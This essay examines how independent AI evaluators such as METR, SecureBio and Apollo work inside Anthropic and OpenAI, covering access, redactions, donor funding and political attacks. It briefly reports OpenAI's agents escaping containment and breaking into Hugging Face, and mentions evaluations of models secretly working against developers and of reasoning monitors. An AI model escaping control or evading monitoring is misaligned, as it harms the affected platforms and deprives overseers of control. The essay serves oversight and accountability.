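METR's publication of unwelcome results is evidence of honesty, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a biased evaluator would have been to publish them too. If an honest evaluator would certainly have published the programmer trial, and a biased one would have done so half the time to protect its reputation, publication only doubles the odds that METR is honest. Someone who initially thought METR equally likely to be honest or biased should end up about 67% confident that it is honest. Outsiders also see only what METR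 published, so they don't know whether it has abandoned other studies or softened other conclusions.

The trial also came too early to test Bass's version of the charge. METR published it in July 2025, before Anthropic's valuation had made Good Ventures' shares worth billions and before METR raised its $71 million. A pressure that grew with the value of the shares would have been much weaker then. METR also has no record from before it depended on safety-focused donors, who give mainly to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, because such donors were already funding ARC when the evaluation team began there.

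Even if METR's findings were always accurate, its choice of questions would still need examining. METR studied programmers because it wanted early warning that AI was speeding up its own development, a concern its donors share. It could still pay little attention to fraud or discrimination by AI, subjects that other donors might have chosen. This specialisation is not improper, but it matters when politicians or companies treat METR's findings as a full account of whether AI is safe.

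Checking METR's measurements would require something closer to the repeat readings in Gujarat. A second evaluator, with different donors and no friends at the company, would have to test the same unreleased model for the same length of time, without seeing METR's results. If several such comparisons showed that METR consistently judged Anthropic more leniently than OpenAI, critics would have evidence of favouritism. Britain's AI Security Institute has public funding and the necessary expertise, but it is also one of METR's donors. Any other evaluator would first need the AI companies to grant it access.

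## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI: access, redaction and the right to publish

METR had so little access in its first tests for AI companies that it later asked people not to call them audits. In a May 2024 clarification about its work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, it described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR worked under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. The GPT-4 testers never had the final version and could not fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning, or further training on particular tasks, can bring out abilities that ordinary use does not reveal.

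Two years later METR could criticise a company in public. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR thought the survey's size, questions and framing meant it provided little evidence about overall risk.

A company can decide what an evaluator sees, how long the work lasts and which passages of the report the public can read, even if it pays the evaluator nothing and can't stop a critical report.

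### The Hugging Face inquiry

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two nonprofits that study the risk of losing control of AI, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. METR supplied two employees and a contractor and took no payment, according to CNBC (2026).

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.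 But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

This is unusually direct evidence that a company can influence a monitor it does not pay. The researchers knew that the next inquiry would depend on a company's consent, so OpenAI did not need to threaten anyone. They wanted such inquiries to continue, which is a public-spirited motive, but it would still tend to soften their wording. The effect on the substance was probably limited. The researchers said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, and the report still revealed the scale of an incident that embarrassed OpenAI.

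### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which they disclose the conditions of an evaluation and any conflicts of interest. NPR reports one such disclosure by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit that schedule, but then got only four days.

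Other evaluators face similar deadlines. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies AI models' abilities, said companies often give outsiders just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

Short tests make reassuring results more likely. If SecureBio finds a dangerous ability in four days, the finding is valid despite the short time. If it finds none, the ability may be absent or the testers may have run out of time. The company benefits from the short test even if it only wanted to meet its launch date.

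Readers of an AEF-1 disclosure can take an evaluator's limited time into account, but the standard can't get the evaluator more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power." An evaluator that turned down four days of access might have been given no access at all.

### Promises and negotiations

In September 2026 both companies promised evaluators more freedom. Dario Amodei wrote in his essay of 12 September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same day, and OpenAI soon said that assessors should have "editorial independence."

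Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord with President Trump. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding," and it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could choose a sympathetic evaluator, give it a narrow task and still claim to have kept the pledge.

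The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter called for firmer terms, under which evaluators would control their own findings, have broad access to the companies and be protected from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. On 14 October METR also proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

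In private, however, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published as recently as 5 October, because they feared losing trade secrets, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban is a fairly ordinary precaution, but a company observer is more troubling, because few employees would tell an evaluator something awkward while a colleague listened.

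Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

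The sources were anonymous, but Reuters also saw a contract that lets an AI company bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but in a safety evaluation the confidential information may be the evidence of danger. If the company also decides what counts as confidential, it has close to a veto over what the evaluator publishes.

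### Anthropic's three tiers

One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced a scheme with three levels of access, according to Reuters.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None |
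| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees received Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French account of the announcement, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. This encouragement is a good sign, but it is weaker than the guarantee of private interviews that METR had proposed the day before.

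Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's staff may also work with its competitors, but says it will generally try to share details when a question requires them. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are much better than a veto, under which the public might never learn that METR had found anything. After a redaction, readers would still see the conclusion and know that some of the evidence was missing.

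SecureBio has much less freedom. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Afterwards Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic has reason to start cautiously with an evaluator it hardly knows. But SecureBio now has to criticise the company that will decide whether to expand its access and freedom, which are worth more to an evaluator than most fees.

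The scheme also includes an evaluator that Anthropic pays. In September, Anthropic had announced a partnership with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test Anthropic's models and safeguards. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it would fund the work directly because the work was important and urgent, although it thought the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. NPR found that Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. A harsh report from Faculty could put both contracts at risk for Accenture. The companies did not address this conflict of interest in their press releases about the evaluation work.

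Clubic reports that Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be big enough to meet the financial criterion. But METR has trouble meeting the operational one, since its embedded team can't work without the computers, desks and system access that Anthropic provides.

### The November study

Under a separate arrangement, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research from 12 August to 29 October. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said this project had begun well before the embedded scheme and was not part of it. The report of 5 November shows what happened when METR had unusually deep access and Anthropic had broad rights to redact, but it does not show how Anthropic will treat the six embedded researchers.

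METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, staff surveys and internal analyses. It also conducted about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information because it was too sensitive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of its sources at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.)

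The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was that the pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it was less sure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

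METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, as the cause of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. Employees claimed far more in informal polls, where users of the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought, and because making one researcher faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

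The estimate could be too high for two other reasons. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and performance on these may improve faster than on other tasks. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, while METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot weigh it. Chan and Huamani report that, according to METR, the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment more than METR considered ideal.

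The redactions matter most for the forecast. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This finding has the greatest implications for safety, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR also said that its understanding of them had changed several times as it received more information, and a reader would want to know what changed it.

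McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Both reasons are plausible, but they justify the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic removed a passage to protect the public or its lead over competitors.

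In the published version, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" how much the company's progress was accelerating. Anthropic allowed that criticism to be published, which suggests it was not using redactions simply to hide unwelcome findings. But a reader who already distrusts METR because of its donors has little evidence to check, and the evidence most likely to change their mind may have been redacted.

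It is unclear whether the embedded team's terms would have led to a much fuller report. Those terms allow redactions only in narrow categories, but Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and a study of the pace of research needs those details. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should read the full report. A second evaluator bound to secrecy could also check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the details.

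### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who can tell them which records to ask for and what the records mean. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

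Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the inquiry. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had done or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

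OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that all three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had discussed in their open letter, but gave no details. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors, according to the statement reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It also agreed with the researchers that the whole industry should preserve the ability to monitor advanced models.

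Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is true. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing the same sensitive information or breaching its staff's privacy. The researchers have an interest in denying misconduct, but they invited OpenAI to send them specific concerns directly.

The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder whichever account is true. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious choice is to say nothing. OpenAI could reduce this fear, without discussing the three cases, by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator.

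### OpenAI's four assessors

Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it did not. On 16 November METR was one of the four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

- Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
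- METR will look for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

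The assessors' tasks go well beyond testing a finished model for a few days. OpenAI says assessors can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, depending on the task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information from them, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

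The restrictions on talking to staff are tighter. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts the team without having been approved by OpenAI in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

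Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Formal confirmation can catch an engineer's mistake, and it prevents OpenAI from later dismissing the statement as gossip. But evaluators most need employees' help with problems that the company has not acknowledged. An employee outside the approved group cannot report such a problem confidentially, and may also be deterred by what happened to three colleagues a few weeks earlier.

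Korbak called Altman's pledge of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and topics but agrees that the arrangement falls short of the pledge. He thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House accord, which shows how little the accord requires.

Mowshowitz also doubts that Goodfire is an outside check, because its work looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible future sale would still be a conflict of interest that readers of its findings should know about.

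### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic's October announcement repeated Amodei's comparison with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, and an examiner on the premises is more likely to spot trouble early. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the Hugging Face inquiry quite well, since the researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only because they noticed the gaps and went back.

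Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. METR's team will inevitably miss things because it has to read a constant flow of risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing its own tests. Krell still prefers the scheme to having none, and suggests watching whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

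A bigger difference is that bank examiners have legal authority behind them. Banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, who report to a regulator that can read confidential evidence and order the bank to change. Examiners can therefore do their job without publishing a bank's secrets. METR has no such regulator behind it and depends on persuading the public for its influence, so losing evidence to redaction hurts it far more than confidentiality hurts a bank examiner.

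## The dispute over safety-focused donors: subpoenas, press campaigns and the White House

The questions about METR's donors came late in a dispute that began in Washington in 2023. The dispute first concerned people who advised the government on AI, not people who tested models. It has since spread to campaign groups, reporters and political committees. Many of these share a few donors but do very different work.

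### Advisers paid by a philanthropist

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had helped launch, was paying AI advisers to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December Politico reported on RAND, a research organisation funded mostly by the US government. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and had helped the White House with President Biden's executive order on AI.

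RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who also sat on Horizon's advisory board, spoke openly about wanting influence. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes him telling colleagues that October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quotes a 2017 speech in which he told effective altruists that people in even fairly junior government jobs could "wield incredible influence." RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny wanted a wide range of views in policy analysis, and that RAND did not approach AI mainly as a threat to human existence.

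By the end of 2023, Bordelon was reporting for Politico that effective altruism's billionaires were pouring money into Washington (*How effective altruism, described by some as a cult*). Critics in Politico's stories complained that fear of a future catastrophe distracted officials from present harms such as discrimination. They also argued that requiring licences for powerful models would protect the leading companies from competitors.

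In 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an investigation into outside funding for government AI staff. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* describes his concern that Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, was paying AI staff at the National Security Council and two departments through a programme that lets outside organisations lend employees to the government. Congress's audit office had found in 2022 that the government did not know how often agencies used this programme, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Later that year Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups had broken the law by lobbying on AI without registering as foreign agents. The committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) names the British-based Centre for the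 Governance of AI.

Cruz had a reasonable point about the borrowed staff, because an adviser inside a department can affect a decision before anyone outside knows about it. An evaluator's influence is easier to see because it depends on findings the evaluator publishes.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to ask its critics who was paying them. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company over its plan to restructure, and OpenAI suspected that he was funding or coordinating other opponents of the plan. It sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits:

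- Encode, which campaigns for AI laws
- The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises
- the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks
- Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses
- the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, as well as documents about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had supported. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for the group's communications about the restructuring with journalists, congressional offices, former OpenAI employees and others.

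Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, so it was fair to ask about its funding and its role. Encode and The Midas Project said they had received no money from Musk. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, although most of its later wealth came from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk, its opponent in court, was paying the groups that supported him. That reason covers contracts, donations and messages involving Musk, but not obviously an organisation's conversations with reporters or its work on a state law that was not part of the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career.

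No ruling settled whether Encode had to comply. Calvin said in October 2025 that Encode had sent formal objections and explained that it had no documents about Musk. He said OpenAI had not answered. He added that a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's conduct over evidence in the Musk case more generally, but the judge was not ruling on Encode.

The subpoenas burdened the groups that received them even without a ruling. Johnston said insurers later refused to cover The Midas Project because of the subpoena. A group with a handful of staff may have to stop its other work to respond, while a large company can hire lawyers.

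### Reporters paid by Tarbell

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms, whose editors decide what they publish. Its donors have included Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. In May, the New York Post investigation *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026) claimed that effective altruists had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in leading newsrooms. In September, Crozier (2026) made a related charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the Washington Examiner. Protos reported that Bass, whose post about METR had gone viral that week, also claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped pay for Tarbell.

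The newsrooms had agreed to take the reporters, though "embedded" makes them sound like infiltrators. But Tarbell decides which subject gets extra reporters. An editor who could not otherwise afford an AI reporter will publish more stories about AI, and the donors can expect some of those stories to be about dangers that worry them.

Coverage of OpenAI's subpoenas illustrates the problem. NBC News published one of the fullest accounts, by a reporter whose job Tarbell supported. The Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor, had received one of the subpoenas. Readers should know about this connection, but it gives them little reason to doubt the story, because the recipients had described the demands publicly and OpenAI defended sending the subpoenas.

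The Post's owner, News Corp, also has a tie to the industry. In 2024 it signed a deal to license its journalism, including the Post's, to OpenAI, reportedly for more than $250 million over five years. The deal does not discredit the Post's investigation, but a reader who distrusts a Tarbell reporter because of a grant should apply the same standard to the Post.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the memo

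David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, was the first in the administration to attack the donors. He claimed that distrust of AI was the product of a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires (Roytburg, 2025). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Sacks also accused them of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering." Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

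Officials repeated the charge after Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, at first thought the post was satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effective giving.

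A memo on the movement circulated inside the White House the following week. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls it a White House memo, but Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, report in *Scoop* that its author is a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House. The memo is therefore evidence of what Trump's allies wanted him to think, not of a government decision.

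The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and listed Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built its network. A passage in the memo on "the Anthropic knot" described their family tie to Holden Karnofsky. The adviser also accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families" and brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not directly tie any of these to Dario Amodei. Both Amodeis have said they do not identify with the movement.

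Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. The memo gave readers many reasons to dislike him and his friends, but no information about whether AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. In Cash and colleagues' terms, this was an attack on legitimacy, so better evidence from evaluators would do little to counter it.

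Senior officials took the risks more seriously than the slogans suggest. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been meeting colleagues almost daily to discuss possible safeguards. Five days after the memo became public, Trump signed the accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators.

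Some of those officials also had doubts about Sacks's interests and privately looked into whether he could profit by blocking regulation. As czar, he had to ensure that his firm sold some, but not all, of its AI holdings. His remaining investments don't disprove his argument, just as Moskovitz's shares don't disprove METR's measurements, but they make it odd for him to treat someone else's financial interest as the decisive objection.

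### What Congress investigated

By the start of December, Congress had apparently not opened the investigation Bass demanded. Several inquiries covered subjects similar enough to cause confusion.

In July 2026 six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to look into foreign influence on AI policy, according to Rep. Gooden's office. In September two House committee chairmen wrote to the Treasury and the tax authorities about nonprofits that oppose data centres. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) reports that their letter concerned a network tied to Neville Roy Singham, a Shanghai-based billionaire, that had allegedly moved $278 million to American groups. Singham is not one of the donors behind METR, Epoch or Tarbell. Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry that month concerned OpenAI's conduct over Hugging Face, according to Scripps News' *Senators from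 both parties question OpenAI on breach*.

Democrats won both chambers in November and will control subpoenas from 3 January 2027. The late November entries in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) concern Google, Nvidia and contractors to the Department of Homeland Security. Congress is therefore now less likely to subpoena the safety donors, though the administration could still use the tax authorities or the Justice Department against them.

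### Political money on both sides

The donors' critics have a stronger case on election spending. Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, campaigns for AI safeguards and passes money to three super PACs. These political committees can spend unlimited amounts on elections but must disclose who funds them.

Public First Action's only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that the group had sent at least $5.5 million to the super PACs, so that money must have come from other donors, whom the group would not name. Six people had also given to the super PACs directly and openly, including two Anthropic researchers. The largest donor of the six, Michael Cohen of the University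 of California, Berkeley, said he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending.

| Group | What it wants | Known donors | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic | Who gave at least $5.5 million for super PACs |
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | Lighter federal rules | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, Joe Lonsdale, Ron Conway | Nothing about its direct donors |
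| Build American AI | Lighter federal rules | Leading the Future | Probably other donors |
| Innovation Council Action | Trump's AI policy | None | All its donors |

The industry's side was much richer: the super PAC Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It was also more open about its election money than Public First Action, which declined to discuss its donors. This was embarrassing for Public First Action, which lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future's openness has limits too, because Brockman, OpenAI's president, gives in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI say that it is staying out of the elections.

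Anthropic's condition doesn't prevent its $20 million from indirectly helping to pay for the election campaign. If the money covers Public First Action's staff, polling and policy work, the group can send more of its other donations to the super PACs.

Transformer receives money from safety-focused donors through its owner, the Tarbell Center, yet it criticised a group on their side of the argument. This is better evidence of editorial freedom than a written promise, although one article cannot show how often Transformer skips such stories.

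### Three different charges

METR, Encode, Tarbell and Public First Action do different kinds of work, though critics often treat them as a single operation. METR runs tests that other people can in principle repeat. Encode argues for laws and does not claim to be neutral. Tarbell's reporters have editors and can publish corrections. Public First Action tries to influence who wins elections. A shared donor may explain why all four exist, but a misleading campaign advert from Public First Action would not be evidence of errors in METR's tests.

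Critics also treat three charges as one, though each needs different evidence. The best supported is that donors choose which risks people study. Epoch depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, and Horizon and Tarbell exist largely because philanthropists wanted more people working on AI. Even supporters concede this. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at an effective altruism conference, told AFP that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI safety seriously today.

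Defenders of these donors usually say that somebody has to pay for neglected subjects, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that the donors picked a real problem. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, adds that global health has received much more of the movement's money than AI. His point is a good reply to Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, whose headline figure is mostly money that donors have promised but not yet spent. But it doesn't help a researcher who studies discrimination by AI and cannot find a funder.

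There is much less evidence that donors buy conclusions. *INVESTIGATION*, from the student newspaper The Stanford Review, argues that effective altruists planned the campaign for an AI slowdown. It found that Encode and Guidelight had helped to organise an open letter from 1,300 AI company employees a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. It also linked both groups to effective altruism through their donors or their leaders' careers. Organising the letter clearly took some coordination, but people who already feared rogue AI would have reacted to the attack in much the same way without a donor's instructions.

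Proof that donors influence findings could be an email asking for a different finding, or a grant that ended after an unwelcome one. Egeland and Pelopidas found such cases when they interviewed nuclear analysts in confidence. Nobody seems to have published similar interviews with the staff of AI groups, so the lack of known cases there is only mildly reassuring. METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down is stronger evidence against the charge, at least for METR.

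The third charge is that the whole network serves Anthropic's commercial interest. The best evidence is Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, because a company with a stake in the rules paid a group that campaigns on them. The donors' Anthropic shares add to the suspicion, and Pirate Wires (2026) expects well over $100 billion in pledged shares to become available for philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The suspicion extends beyond Trump's allies. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published in a left-wing magazine, suggests that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending their investors' money.

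In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, replies that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about existential risk, and that the most worried often resign in order to speak. A company that wanted to spread fear as marketing would encourage them to talk. This counts against a crude version of the charge, but a company might still want frightening messages to come only from its chief executive, who can choose the remedy that suits the company.

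The regulatory capture argument depends on what the rules say. A costly licence for every developer would hurt small rivals most. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it gives Anthropic little protection from start-ups. Several of the groups also support policies that would hurt Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, whose co-founder Jaan Tallinn is an early Anthropic investor, has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which would presumably hurt Anthropic's investors. The charge is plausible for money that Anthropic itself gives, but weak for the network as a whole.

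By late 2026 some of the criticism was no longer about AI. Fox News attacked Coefficient Giving for grants to groups that wanted to defund the police. The grants were part of a $130 million criminal justice programme that Coefficient said it had stopped funding in 2021. Coefficient pointed out that it had also paid the American Conservative Union to work on criminal justice. The grants are some evidence of the politics of Coefficient's founders at the time, but they are irrelevant to whether an AI model can escape its developer's control.

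### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory had a bigger and richer host than any of these AI groups, but still lost most of its staff. The research group, which Alex Stamos founded in 2019, studied how false claims and abuse spread online. Its early money came largely from philanthropists such as Craigslist founder Craig Newmark, and it later received a federal research grant. During the 2020 election it worked with the University of Washington and others to track rumours about voting, and told social media companies about posts that seemed to break their rules.

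Republicans in Congress said the project was a front for government censorship. The researchers had flagged just under 5,000 links, and the companies labelled, restricted or removed about 35% of them. Critics wrongly claimed that the project had got nearly 22 million tweets labelled as misinformation. That figure, central to their accusation, was the number of tweets about the main rumours that the researchers had counted for their final report. People could still reasonably object to a university group with government contacts reporting citizens' posts at all.

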